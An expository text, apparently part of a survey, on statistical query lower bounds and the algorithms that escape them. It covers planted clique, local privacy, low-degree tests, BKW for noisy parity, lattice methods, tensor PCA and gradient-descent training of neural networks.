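Moment methods query averages of products of coordinates, as in the hidden-direction problem. Spectral methods compute a d × d matrix from each example, average these matrices, and find the leading eigenvectors of the average. If the matrices are symmetric, the averaging takes d(d + 1)/2 queries, which is about 50 million for d = 10,000. Finding the eigenvectors takes no further queries.

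A spectral method can also avoid estimating the whole matrix. Power iteration finds the leading eigenvector of the average of xxᵀ by starting with a vector u and repeatedly replacing it with the average of (u·x)x, rescaled. Each step requires estimating only a mean vector.

### Planted clique as a check

If SQ lower bounds are a good guide to what efficient algorithms can do, they should agree with the best known algorithms on well-studied problems. Planted clique is a good test because researchers have tried many methods on it. The known polynomial-time algorithms can find a clique hidden in a random graph of n vertices only when the clique has at least on the order of √n vertices.

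Statistical queries need independent examples, so Feldman and colleagues use a version of the planted clique problem with two groups of vertices, left and right. Each example is a row of n bits that records which vertices on the right connect to one vertex on the left. With probability k/n, the bits in k fixed secret positions are all 1 and the rest are random; otherwise, all the bits are random. A sample of n rows then describes a random bipartite graph in which about k vertices on the left all connect to the same k vertices on the right.

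The simplest algorithm queries the average of each bit, which is 1/2 + k/(2n) in the secret positions and 1/2 elsewhere. An average over n rows has a typical error of 1/(2√n), so the algorithm can identify the secret positions once k reaches about √(n log n). Spectral methods only need k to be about √n.

Reyzin states the lower bound as follows: for k at most n^(1/2−δ), with δ any positive constant, finding the positions takes

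n^Ω(log r) queries to VSTAT(n²/(rk²)).

Setting r = n/k² gives the accuracy of n rows, so r is 100 when n = 1,000,000 and k = 100. As n grows with k = n^(1/2−δ), r equals n^(2δ) and the bound becomes n^Ω(log n), which is superpolynomial. At k = √n, r falls to 1 and the bound becomes trivial, which is also where the polynomial-time algorithms start to work.

For cliques smaller than √n, the bound also has the same form as the running time of the fastest known algorithm, which is n^O(log n). That algorithm lists all sets of 2 log₂ n vertices and, for each set that forms a clique, collects the common neighbors.

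The check depends on splitting the network into rows. If the whole network were one example, one query that tests for a clique of size k would solve the problem, because the model allows query functions that no efficient program can compute. Brennan, Bresler and colleagues warn in *Statistical Query Algorithms and Low-Degree Tests Are Almost Equivalent* (2020) that different ways of splitting a problem into examples can give very different query counts. They suggest replacing one network with edge probability p by m denser ones that share the clique and have edge probability p^(1/m). Keeping only the edges found in all m recovers a network with edge probability p, so the problem is as hard as before, but each example alone carries little information.

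### From tolerance to sample size

Researchers often take a lower bound against VSTAT(m) to mean that efficient algorithms need more than m examples. This is a heuristic, because the oracle's errors may be adversarial, whereas sampling errors are random.

An adversarial oracle can cause much larger errors than random sampling does. Suppose a spectral method queries every entry of a 10,000 × 10,000 covariance matrix with tolerance 0.001, roughly the accuracy that a million examples give. The oracle can add 0.001 to every entry, which raises the estimated variance in the direction (1, 1, …, 1) by 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. In a real sample of a million standard Gaussian points, the errors mostly cancel, and the estimated variance is off by at most about 0.2 in any direction. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.2 against the adversary would require a tolerance of 0.00002, which corresponds to 2.5 billion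 examples under the usual conversion.

Better queries sometimes avoid the problem, as power iteration does here. But an algorithm could in principle succeed on m real examples even when every efficient SQ algorithm fails with VSTAT(m). Brennan and colleagues point to random constraint satisfaction problems, where efficient algorithms with access to VSTAT need polynomially more accuracy than the statistical dimension suggests. A low-degree polynomial test may then succeed with fewer examples than the VSTAT bound seems to require.

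The one-bit oracle evaluates a yes/no function on one fresh example. If a problem has statistical dimension D at threshold γ, an algorithm using this oracle provably needs at least the smaller of D/4 and a constant multiple of 1/γ calls, and therefore at least that many examples. In the clique problem, each example is a row of the network. With n = 1,000,000 and k = 100, the bound is (n/k)² = 100 million rows, up to a constant factor, but the network has only a million.

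But the one-bit oracle is too strict in another way, since a real program can keep each row and use it for all its queries. VSTAT answers many queries, each with the accuracy that the same sample size would give, but its errors can be adversarial, so neither oracle matches an ordinary program exactly.

The conversion can also underestimate how much data an SQ algorithm needs if its queries are adaptive, as in gradient descent. Feldman, Guzmán and Vempala could not show that their adaptive methods work with as few examples as the accuracy of a single query suggests.

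### Learning from private answers

Local differential privacy is a rule for collecting data without a trusted collector. Each person randomizes their own data before sending anything. With parameter α, the rule requires that changing a person's data point changes the probability of sending any particular message by a factor of at most e^α.

Randomized response is a simple example. Each person answers a yes/no question truthfully with probability 3/4 and gives the opposite answer otherwise. The factor is 3, so α is about 1.1. If the true share of "yes" is p, the reported share is 1/4 + p/2 on average, and the collector can recover p by subtracting 1/4 and doubling. This is Kearns's correction with η = 1/4, applied to answers instead of labels.

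Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues proved in *What Can We Learn Privately?* (2008) that learning under this rule is equivalent to learning from statistical queries, up to polynomial factors. To answer a query q, the collector averages messages from a fresh group of people, each of whom sends the value of q on their data plus random noise. The group needs about 1/(α²τ²) people, up to a logarithmic factor.

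The other direction is less obvious: an SQ algorithm must imitate the random messages without seeing anyone's data. The probability that a random person sends message w is

p(w) = E[probability that a person with data z sends w],

an average of a function of one data point. The algorithm draws a candidate w from the distribution q₀ of messages that some fixed, made-up data point would produce. It then estimates p(w) with a query and keeps w with probability p(w)/(q₀(w)e^α), or tries again. The privacy rule guarantees that this ratio is at most 1, and on average about e^α attempts are enough. The kept messages have almost the same distribution as real ones.

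SQ lower bounds therefore apply to every locally private learner, even one with unlimited computing power. For fixed α, such a learner needs data from superpolynomially many people to guarantee error noticeably below η for halfspaces with Massart noise. Learning parities also requires data from superpolynomially many people under local privacy, although a trusted collector who sees the raw data can learn them privately from about d/(αε) examples.

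Kasiviswanathan and colleagues also show that some problems take far fewer queries when each query can depend on earlier answers, so a private survey sometimes needs a second round. In their example, half of the inputs have labels that reveal single bits of a secret string, and the other half are labeled by the parity that the string defines, possibly with every label reversed. An adaptive algorithm learns the string with d queries and then uses one more to check for the reversal. If all the queries must be fixed in advance, the algorithm has to detect the reversal without knowing the parity, and its error stays near 25% unless it makes exponentially many queries.

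### Evolution as a learning algorithm

Valiant proposed a model of evolution in which an organism's behavior is a function r that maps each condition x to an action, +1 or −1, and an ideal function f gives the best action in each condition. The performance of r is E[f(x)r(x)]. In each generation, random mutation produces a pool of variants, and each variant's performance is estimated from a limited number of experiences. Selection picks a variant that beats the current function by a set tolerance or, if there is none, one that performs about equally well. A class of functions is evolvable if this process gets close to any ideal function in the class within polynomially many generations, using pools and samples of polynomial size.

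Performance is the correlation between r and f, so a correlational statistical query (CSQ) algorithm can simulate evolution. In 2008 Vitaly Feldman proved the converse, that evolution can simulate any efficient CSQ algorithm. In Reyzin's outline, the proof first reduces correlational queries to checks of whether a correlation exceeds a threshold, then designs mutations so that selection performs those checks.

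Evolution has the same limits as CSQ algorithms, so parities are not evolvable even on uniformly random inputs. Kanade (2011) notes in *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability* that halfspaces are also not evolvable, even to an accuracy slightly better than guessing, if the process must work for every input distribution.

### Low-degree polynomial tests

Low-degree polynomial tests, which gave the lower bound for drifting halfspaces, choose between two hypotheses using a polynomial in the coordinates of all the examples. A test counts as successful if the polynomial's averages under the two hypotheses differ by more than its standard deviation under the null hypothesis that there is no signal. For example, the squared length of the sum of the examples is a degree-2 polynomial that can detect a nonzero mean. With m examples in d dimensions, a computer can evaluate any polynomial of degree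 k in time (dm)^O(k).

A polynomial test can combine many examples, for instance by multiplying coordinates of different examples, but its degree must be low. A statistical query can apply any bounded function, but only to one example at a time. Brennan and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, low-degree polynomial tests and SQ algorithms nevertheless have almost the same power.

In one direction, if an SQ algorithm solves a detection problem with well under 2^(k/2) queries to VSTAT(m/3), then some polynomial of degree at most k² solves it with 4mk examples. For a million queries, k is about 40, so the polynomial has degree at most about 1,600 and uses about 160m examples. In many cases the degree can be proportional to k.

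Conversely, if a polynomial of degree k succeeds on m examples, then the statistical dimension is at most (2m/m′)^O(k) for some sample size m′ no larger than m. This limits the lower bound that the statistical dimension can prove, but it does not provide an SQ algorithm. The equivalence therefore concerns this method of proof more directly than it concerns the algorithms.

The main condition is that no complicated function of a few examples can reveal the signal. Planted clique violates this condition when the whole network counts as one example, because a query that checks for the clique solves the problem, while polynomials of degree well below log² n fail for cliques much smaller than √n. Adding a little noise usually restores the condition when the coordinates are independent under the null hypothesis. If each coordinate has a 5% chance of being replaced by a fresh random value, the average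 of a product of 400 different coordinates is multiplied by 0.95^400, or about one billionth, but averages of low-degree products barely change.

The equivalence lets researchers carry lower bounds from one framework to the other. For example, tensor principal component analysis involves detecting a hidden direction in noisy n × n × n arrays of numbers. Known bounds for polynomials imply that SQ algorithms for this task need either a superpolynomial number of queries or queries as accurate as estimates from about n^1.5 arrays. The best polynomial-time algorithms use the same number of arrays, up to logarithmic factors.

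### The low-degree conjecture

In 2018 Samuel Hopkins conjectured that, for problems that meet certain conditions, if low-degree polynomials fail, then every efficient algorithm fails. For networks, the null hypothesis must be that a fair coin flip decides whether each possible edge is present. Renumbering the n vertices must not change the distribution with a hidden signal, and independent noise must replace a fixed fraction of the edges with fresh coin flips. If polynomials of degree D then have only a bounded advantage, no algorithm should reliably detect the signal in time much below n^D, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

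The noise is meant to rule out fragile algebraic methods such as Gaussian elimination, and the symmetry is meant to stop an algorithm from using vertices with a known special role.

*The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample that meets all the conditions. The network encodes values of a random polynomial over a finite field so that every small set of edges is distributed exactly like coin flips. Real polynomials in the edges have zero advantage up to degree n^(1−O(ε)), where ε is the noise rate. But a decoding method for error-correcting codes can recover the hidden polynomial even when most of its values are wrong. The algorithm tries every choice of about log n special vertices and runs the decoder on each, so it takes time n^O(log n), far less than the conjectured minimum.

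A second example in the same paper drops the requirement that entries be independent under the null hypothesis. Polynomials of degree up to about n^(1/3) cannot distinguish the example's two distributions over n × n matrices, but the largest eigenvalue can, even with noise. Researchers had generally assumed that low-degree polynomials could imitate such simple spectral tests.

The 2025 result left open the version that matters most in practice, in which the failure of polynomials of degree slightly above log n rules out polynomial time. Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, disproved that too. The edges of Mao's network again come from hidden polynomials, and every set of up to about (log n)² edges looks random. (Other versions of the construction raise the exponent.)

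Mao's test takes a number of vertices proportional to log n as anchors and about √n others. For each of the others, it lists all products of up to s of the bits that record its edges to the anchors, where s grows like log n. In a random network, these lists are almost certainly linearly independent modulo 2. In the planted one, products of hidden polynomials are polynomials of fairly low degree, so the lists lie in a space too small for all of them to be independent. If the noise rate is a small enough constant, noise leaves enough lists unchanged that some remain dependent. The test runs in time O(n²), proportional to the size of the network.

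These counterexamples weaken the inference from an SQ or low-degree lower bound to a claim about all efficient, noise-tolerant algorithms. The SQ lower bounds and their near-equivalence with low-degree bounds are theorems, so the counterexamples do not affect them. Buhai and colleagues still regard the failure of low-degree polynomials as evidence of hardness, but say that a theory built on it needs more care.

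A version of the conjecture does hold under a stricter symmetry condition. Mao cites a 2026 theorem for planted distributions that stay the same under every rearrangement of their coordinates, not just a renumbering of vertices. If polynomials of high enough degree have a vanishing advantage on such a distribution, no test can detect the signal after noise, however long it runs. Most problems of interest have less symmetry. For those, Mao suggests excluding algebraic structure that an efficient algorithm can still detect after noise, but nobody has yet found a natural condition that does this.

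## Which algorithms escape a statistical-query lower bound?

Several efficient algorithms solve problems that no efficient statistical query (SQ) algorithm can. Gaussian elimination and lattice basis reduction use exact relations between individual examples, and both fail when more than a little noise disturbs those relations. An algorithm by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman also combines individual examples and tolerates a constant rate of wrong labels, but it is far slower than Gaussian elimination is on clean labels. Spectral methods for noisy tensors need less data than SQ algorithms because random sampling errors do less damage than the worst-case errors the SQ oracle may make.

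### Gaussian elimination

If labels are 0 or 1, a parity function on three bits has the form c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₃x₃ modulo 2, where each c is 1 if the parity includes that bit. Every example gives one equation:

| Input | Label | Equation modulo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 | c₁ + c₂ = 1 |
| 011 | 1 | c₂ + c₃ = 1 |
| 111 | 0 | c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 0 |

Adding the first equation to the third cancels c₁ and c₂ and leaves c₃ = 1. The second equation then gives c₂ = 0 and the first gives c₁ = 1, so the hidden function is the parity of bits 1 and 3.

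Now suppose noise flips the second label. The same steps give c₃ = 1, c₂ = 1 and c₁ = 0, which is the parity of bits 2 and 3. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so this one wrong label reduces the learner's accuracy from 100% to 50%. Flipping either of the other labels instead would also reduce it to 50%, because each set of labels gives these equations a different solution.

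On n-bit inputs, Gaussian elimination needs n linearly independent examples and about n³ steps. The SQ bound doesn't apply to it because it adds equations from different examples, which a single statistical query cannot do.

Blum, Kalai and Wasserman studied queries that can involve several examples together. With n examples per query, one query is enough to find each bit c_i. The query is for the probability that n random examples are linearly independent and that elimination on them gives c_i = 1. For uniformly random inputs, this probability is about 0.29 if c_i = 1 and 0 otherwise.

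Querying O(log n) examples at a time, instead of one, does not help an efficient algorithm predict better than guessing. Fixing all but one of the examples in such a query, along with a guess at all the labels, leaves a function of a single input. A single-example query can check whether this function correlates with the label. If it does, the algorithm already has a predictor that beats guessing. If almost no choice of fixed examples gives a correlation, the original query has nearly the same answer as it would if the labels were coin flips, and the algorithm can estimate that answer from unlabeled inputs. The estimate sums one term for every possible set of labels, so the number of examples per query can grow only logarithmically.

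### Waiting for a clean batch

Learning parity with noise (LPN) is the problem of finding a hidden parity from examples with randomly flipped labels. If the flip rate η is very low, the learner can still succeed by running Gaussian elimination on enough batches of n linearly independent examples and testing each resulting parity on fresh data. The correct parity agrees with about a fraction 1 − η of the labels, while any other agrees with about half.

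A batch has no wrong labels with probability (1 − η)^n. For n = 100 bits, the learner needs about 3 batches on average at η = 1%, but 38,000 at 10% and 3 trillion at 25%. For small η, the number of batches is about e^(ηn), which is polynomial in n only if η is at most a constant multiple of (log n)/n. Linear programming on small batches, which learns halfspaces when OPT is tiny, has a similar limit.

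At low noise rates, no known algorithm is much faster than searching for a clean batch. Mao (2026), in *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic*, gives e^Θ(ηn) as the best known running time whenever η shrinks faster than 1/log n. Cryptographers conjecture that LPN remains hard even when η is around (log² n)/n, just above the range where clean batches are common enough to find in polynomial time.

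### Adding only a few examples

At higher noise rates, the trouble with elimination is that it adds too many labels together. A sum of t labels is right if an even number of them are wrong. When the flips are independent, this happens with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2η)^t / 2.

Each added label therefore multiplies the signal by 1 − 2η, the factor that Kearns's correction divides out once. A learner can recover the signal by majority vote over roughly 1/(1 − 2η)^(2t) sums of t labels each. On 100 bits, elimination typically adds about 50 examples to isolate one bit of the target. At η = 1/4, the vote would then need about 10^30 sums, as many as there are parities to try. With sums of 8 examples, the learner would need only about 65,000 sums, times a modest factor for reliability.

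The algorithm in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, usually called BKW after its inventors, finds such short sums by starting with far more examples than it needs to identify the target. For 100 bits, one can divide each input into four blocks of 25:

1. Draw 4 × 2^25 examples, about 134 million, and group them by their last block.
2. In each group, pick one example, add it to all the others and discard it. The last block of every remaining example is now zero. This loses at most 2^25 examples, one for each possible block.
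3. Do the same for the third block and then the second. At least 2^25 examples remain, each the sum of at most 8 original ones, and only their first blocks can be nonzero.
4. Look for the input 100…0. Its label is a noisy copy of c₁.

The first blocks are still uniformly random, so 100…0 appears with probability at least about 63%. If it doesn't, the learner draws new examples. At η = 1/4, about a million votes are enough to determine each bit reliably, which takes around 2 × 10^14 examples in total. The learner can reuse the same examples for the other bits by rearranging the blocks.

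The algorithm chooses which examples to add using only their inputs, so the label flips in each sum remain independent and the formula for the signal holds.

Using more blocks makes each one shorter, so each round needs fewer examples, but every extra block doubles the number of labels in a sum and so squares the signal, weakening it. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman use about (log₂ n)/2 blocks of 2n/log₂ n bits. Each sum then contains about √n/2 examples, and voting adds much less to the total than the 2^(2n/log₂ n) examples needed to fill the groups. For any constant η below 1/2, the total time and the number of examples are both 2^O(n/log n).

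### A class that separates the two models

Dividing the exponent by log n is enough to show that SQ learning and learning from noisy labels are different. Consider parities that use only the first k = log n × log log n of the n bits, with logarithms to base 2. There are 2^k = n^(log log n) of them, any two of which are uncorrelated on uniform inputs, so no efficient SQ algorithm can learn the class. BKW can learn it from noisy labels in time 2^O(k/log k). Since log k is slightly more than log log n, k/log k is less than log n, and the running time is polynomial in n.

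For n = 65,536, k is 64 and the class contains about 1.8 × 10^19 parities. With four blocks of 16 bits and η = 0.1, BKW needs roughly 250 million examples. An SQ algorithm whose tolerance matches the sampling error of an average over that many examples needs about 37 billion queries. The gap widens very slowly as n grows, because log log n is only 8 when n has 77 digits.

The class that BKW learns was the first known to be efficiently learnable from noisy labels but not by any efficient SQ algorithm, so the converse of Kearns's noise theorem is false. But SQ algorithms handle noise rates η close to 1/2 better, with running time polynomial in 1/(1 − 2η). BKW remains polynomial on this class for η up to about 1/2 − 2^(−√log n), and Blum, Kalai and Wasserman did not know how to reach 1/2 − 1/n in polynomial time.

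BKW writes a given input as a sum of O(log n) examples, but for this class, a polynomial-size sample almost always contains O(log log n) examples that add up to that input. An algorithm that could quickly find sums within a constant factor of the shortest length would solve LPN on n bits in time 2^O(√n).

### LPN in late 2026

BKW and a 2005 variant by Vadim Lyubashevsky are still the best known algorithms after more than 20 years, according to *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (Kothari, Lin and Manohar, 2026). Lyubashevsky's variant needs only n^(1+γ) examples for a small constant γ, because it makes artificial examples by adding up random sets of real ones. The artificial labels are noisier, and the running time rises to 2^O(n/log log n).

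Kothari and colleagues adapt both methods to a different task. Given equations with uniformly random labels, their algorithm proves that no parity agrees with noticeably more than half of them. They also show that the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a powerful family of convex relaxations, would need roughly 2^Ω(n) time to prove this, at least when each equation contains a given bit with probability about 1/log n. A method that tolerates noise can therefore be faster than both sum-of-squares and SQ algorithms.

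None of this proves that LPN is hard. In *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) call it a central open question whether the hardness of random LPN instances can be based on the worst-case hardness of some problem.

### Lattice basis reduction

Exact relations can also reveal a secret direction in real-valued data. In the extreme form of the earlier two-cluster problem, the clusters have no width along the secret direction v, so the projection v·z is exactly +1 or −1 for every example z, while z is Gaussian in all perpendicular directions. Earlier efficient methods needed about d² examples in d dimensions, and lower bounds for low-degree polynomials suggested that no efficient method could do better. Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, solve the problem in polynomial time with d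 + 1 examples and prove that no method can reliably recover v exactly from d − 1.

The idea is easiest to see in the plane. Suppose the three examples are

z₁ = (0.2, 1.1), z₂ = (−1.56, −0.08) and z₃ = (1.16, 0.38).

Three vectors in two dimensions always satisfy some linear relation, and here it is z₁ − 2.4z₂ − 3.4z₃ = 0. Projecting both sides onto v gives

s₁ − 2.4s₂ − 3.4s₃ = 0,

where each s is the unknown +1 or −1. The direction v has dropped out, and the only solutions are (+1, −1, +1) and its negative. With the signs known, the equations v·z₁ = 1 and v·z₂ = −1 give v = (0.6, 0.8).

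In 100 dimensions there are 2^101 sign patterns, too many to try. The LLL algorithm (Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász, 1982) makes the search feasible. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors, and LLL finds a nonzero lattice vector at most about 2^(d/2) times as long as the shortest one. Zadik and colleagues build a lattice whose vectors each record whole numbers m₁, m₂, … and one extra coordinate, a huge multiple of λ₁m₁ + λ₂m₂ + …, where the λs are the coefficients of the linear relation. Such a vector can be short only if this sum is almost exactly zero. The correct signs give a vector of length about √d, and every other vector, apart from its multiples, is almost certainly too long for LLL to return.

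The method needs extreme precision. It computes each λ to more than d⁴ binary digits, and it fails if the projections v·z deviate from ±1 by an amount that shrinks only polynomially with d.

Diakonikolas and Kane (2021), in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction*, independently found a similar algorithm that tolerates deviations of about 2^(−Ω(d)). It uses 2d examples, which satisfy d linear relations, so a wrong list of whole numbers is much less likely to fit them all by chance than to fit a single relation. With d + 1 examples, which satisfy only one, it would tolerate deviations of only about 2^(−Ω(d²)). LLL can be off by an exponential factor, so they do not expect to improve much on 2^(−Ω(d)).

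Their algorithm also works when the projections take any fixed number of known values. The 2024 SQ lower bound by Diakonikolas and colleagues covers such distributions, so LLL provably outperforms every efficient SQ algorithm on some of them. For the ten-point distribution that matches 19 Gaussian moments, an SQ algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance of about d^(−4.5), up to constants and slack in the exponent. An average over d⁹ examples has that accuracy. In 100 dimensions that is 10^18 examples, while LLL uses 200.

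### Tensor PCA and the direction of errors

In tensor principal component analysis (tensor PCA), each example is an array of numbers with k indices, each running from 1 to d. Every entry contains independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. The goal is to estimate the mean array, which is an outer product of k vectors, scaled so that its squared entries add up to 1. For k = 2, each example is the same rank-one matrix plus fresh noise.

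The best known efficient approach for k of 3 or more is a spectral method by Emile Richard and Andrea Montanari. It averages the arrays, rearranges the result into a matrix and computes the leading singular vectors. Dudeja and Hsu (2020), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Tensor PCA*, worked out how much data SQ algorithms need with polynomially many queries. For d = 100, leaving out constants:

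| Hidden average | Enough in principle | Spectral method | SQ algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix, same vector twice | d = 100 | d = 100 | d² = 10,000 |
| Three indices, same vector | d = 100 | d^1.5 = 1,000 | d² = 10,000 |
| Three indices, different vectors | d = 100 | d^1.5 = 1,000 | d³ = 1,000,000 |

The bound of d^1.5 that Brennan and colleagues obtained for three indices from the statistical dimension is therefore true but too low.

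Power iteration on matrices shows where the loss comes from. Its random starting vector has an inner product of about 1/√d with the hidden vector. Multiplying the starting vector by the average of n sampled matrices introduces a sampling error of length about √(d/n). But this error points in a random direction, so its component along the hidden vector is only about 1/√n. For d = 100 and n = 1,000, the starting inner product is about 0.1 and the error along the hidden vector is about 0.03. One step raises the inner product to roughly 0.3, and further steps increase it.

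The SQ oracle's error can have the same length, 0.32, and point directly against the signal, which is more than enough to cancel the signal. To prevent this, √(d/n) must be smaller than 1/√d, so n must exceed d².

Dudeja and Hsu describe two similar cases. One is estimating the average of d × d matrices to within 0.1, when no matrix stretches any vector. A sample of about log d matrices is enough, but SQ algorithms need the accuracy that a sample of about d matrices would give. The other is a sparse version of LPN, discussed below. They conclude that the SQ bound is no evidence that tensor PCA is hard for other efficient algorithms. The bound can still matter in practice, because an SQ algorithm does not depend on the sampling errors behaving as the model assumes.

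### Are the escapes all brittle?

A little noise stops Gaussian elimination and LLL, but the spectral method for tensor PCA works well on very noisy data. The spectral method is therefore an exception to a common defense of SQ and low-degree lower bounds, which is that only brittle algorithms like elimination and LLL get around them.

Whether LLL works also depends on where the noise falls. In the clustering problem that LLL solves, the data are Gaussian in d − 1 directions and exact only along the remaining direction, v. Zadik and colleagues expect LLL to fail if every example z becomes √(1 − δ²) z + δz′, where z′ is fresh Gaussian noise and δ is any small constant, because this blurs the values along v too. They point out that planted clique is noiseless in the same sense, since redrawing even a small share of the connections at random would destroy the clique. Low-degree bounds are therefore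 better evidence that it is hard to find an unusually dense group of vertices than that it is hard to find a perfect clique, although nobody has found a lattice attack on either problem.

BKW is a more direct counterexample, because it relies on exact relations and still tolerates wrong labels. The relations are between inputs, so label noise doesn't affect them. The noise only weakens the signal in each sum of labels, and averaging can restore it if the sums are short. But noise removes most of the advantage over SQ algorithms. The time to learn a parity falls from exponential to about n³ with clean labels, but only to 2^O(n/log n) at a constant noise rate.

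In noisy k-XOR, the sparse version of LPN, the advantage shrinks as noise increases. Each example involves only k of the n bits, and the task is to distinguish the labels from coin flips. Dudeja and Hsu cite a result that SQ algorithms for finding the hidden bits need about n^k examples, which is 10^20 for k = 5 and n = 10,000. Comparing examples in pairs reduces this to about n^(k/2), or 10^10. A sample of that size probably contains two examples that involve the same five bits. At noise rate η, their labels agree with probability 1/2 + (1 − 2η)²/2, compared with 1/2 for coin flips. With a constant number of such pairs, the comparison works at any constant noise rate below 1/2.

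When wrong labels are rare, elimination reduces the number of examples needed much further. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) gives a method that needs slightly more than n^1.6 examples, or 2.5 million, when the noise rate is just below n^(−0.8), or about 6 in 10,000. The method sets aside about 1,600 of the bits and keeps the examples with exactly two of their five bits outside this set. Each of these examples links two outside bits, and adding those around a closed loop of links cancels all the outside bits. Elimination then combines the loops until the remaining bits cancel too. The final sum contains on the order of 1,600 examples, few enough that their labels are usually all correct and therefore add up to 0.

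Low-degree bounds predict that the problem is hard below n^(k/2) examples at every noise rate, so at low rates they are wrong. At high noise rates, they agree with the known algorithms. Mao gives an algorithm that runs in time n^(D+O(1)) and, for fixed k, needs about

n^(k/2) / [D^(k/2−1) × (1 − 2η)²]

examples, and proves that polynomials of degree D cannot succeed with substantially fewer. Nobody knows exactly where the problem becomes hard between these extremes. Bangachev poses it as an open problem to find a rule that takes the noise rate into account and does not contradict any of the known algorithms.

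## Does training a neural network by gradient descent count as using statistical queries?

Whether gradient descent counts depends on how many examples each step averages over and how precisely the computer records the average. With large batches and coarse rounding, gradient descent can learn only what a statistical query (SQ) algorithm could, so the lower bounds apply. With small batches and fine rounding, it can in principle imitate any learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination, but the networks that do so are highly artificial. Training ordinary networks on parity functions takes roughly as much computation as the SQ bounds predict.

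### Batch size and rounding

Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, consider T training steps on a model with p weights. Each step averages the gradient over b fresh examples, keeps every coordinate between −1 and 1, and rounds it to a multiple of ρ. They prove two main results:

- If bρ < 1/8, then for any algorithm that learns from examples there is a model on which gradient descent does essentially as well. If the algorithm is efficient, a neural network of polynomial size is enough.
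- If bρ² exceeds a constant times log(Tp/δ), some SQ algorithm matches gradient descent to within an error of δ, using Tp queries of tolerance ρ/8.

For ρ = 2^−10, or about 0.001, the first condition holds for batches of up to 127 examples. The second requires batches of about a million examples, times a logarithmic factor. Gradient descent can always do at least as much as an SQ algorithm, but nobody knows exactly how powerful it is between these two batch sizes.

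The second result holds because, when the sampling error (about 1/√b) is much smaller than ρ, the rounded gradient is also a valid answer from an SQ oracle with tolerance close to ρ.

The first result uses the fact that an average of b zeros and ones is a multiple of 1/b. If the error is below 1/(2b), the learner can round the answer to recover the exact number of examples in the batch that have some property. It can use these counts to read out a single example. The learner counts how many examples start with 1 and picks the first bit at random in proportion to the counts. It then draws a new batch and considers only the examples that start with the chosen bit. It continues until just one example in a batch matches all the bits chosen so far, and the counts for that batch reveal the example's remaining bits. This produces a properly random example, which the learner can store and pass to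 Gaussian elimination.

Full-batch training uses the same m examples at every step. It can imitate any algorithm that learns from m examples if ρ < 1/(8m). The proof that it stays within SQ limits needs far more data than the proof for fresh batches, because later gradients depend on examples that have already influenced the weights. The full-batch proof requires mρ² to exceed about Tp log(1/ρ), which means around 10^17 examples for ρ = 0.001, a million weights and 10,000 steps.

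The limits on learning parities do not depend on adversarial rounding. Boix-Adserà, in *Average-case statistical query algorithms*, reports a bound by Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon for gradients averaged over the whole distribution, with Gaussian noise added at each step. For a random parity on n bits, the network's accuracy is at most

1/2 + R × 2^(−n/4) × √p × T,

where R is the largest possible change to a weight in one step divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Like the earlier limit for parities, this holds for any architecture, loss and starting weights. With 200 bits, a billion weights, a million steps and R = 100, the accuracy is at most 50.3%.

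### A network with a learning algorithm inside

Abbe and colleagues imitate an arbitrary algorithm by making gradient steps act as queries. Suppose labels are 0 or 1 and the model is f(x) = 1 − w·Φ(x), where the coordinates of Φ are the functions to be averaged. At w = 0 the model predicts 1 for every input, so only examples labeled 0 contribute to the gradient of the squared loss. One step of size 1 then stores in w the batch average of Φ(x), with examples labeled 1 counted as zero. The rest of the network is a circuit that reads the stored answers, computes the next query and directs the next gradient to an unused weight.

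The designer therefore has to write the entire learning algorithm into the starting weights. The activation function also needs flat stretches so that training doesn't change the circuit. Abbe and colleagues write that such a network "doesn't look anything like deep learning in current practice". They also stress that the theorem gives a different network for each algorithm. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no single network can learn everything that is efficiently learnable.

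Rounding alone does not keep ordinary training within SQ limits. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers have 24 significant bits, and with ρ = 2^−24 the first condition allows batches of up to about two million examples. Experiments are needed to determine whether training ordinary networks ever exceeds SQ limits in practice.

### What ordinary networks do with sparse parities

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained standard networks to compute the parity of k hidden bits out of n, with n = 10, 20 and 30, k = 2, 3 and 4, and batches of 1 to 1,024 fresh examples. They tried 15 network configurations, including two-layer networks with 10 to 1,000 hidden units, each with three loss functions and three kinds of random starting weights. For every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy on 8,192 test examples within 100,000 steps, using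 at least one of four learning rates. Small transformers also succeeded if the batches had at least 16 examples.

With n = 30 and k = 4, there are 27,405 possible sets of hidden bits. An SQ algorithm needs on the order of n^k queries at a fixed tolerance, and the number of training steps also grew like n raised to a multiple of k. The growth was steeper on larger problems.

In most runs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose suddenly. None of a million runs succeeded early, as some would have if training were a random search. Barak and colleagues explain the pattern using a single neuron, max(0, w·x), whose weights all start at 1. Bits and labels are ±1, and the loss is −y times the neuron's output. The gradient for weight i is the average of −y x_i, with inputs whose sum is negative counted as zero. If bit i belongs to the parity, multiplying y by x_i cancels that bit and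 leaves a parity of k − 1 bits. Otherwise the product is a parity of k + 1 bits, which correlates more weakly with the sign of the sum.

For n = 31 and k = 4, the gradient has a magnitude of about 0.0025 for the four relevant weights and 0.0003 for the others. A few million examples are enough to distinguish the two groups. In general the difference is about n^(−(k−1)/2), so finding the hidden bits this way takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. With small batches, the relevant weights gradually grow larger than the others long before the accuracy improves. The method also tolerates randomly flipped labels.

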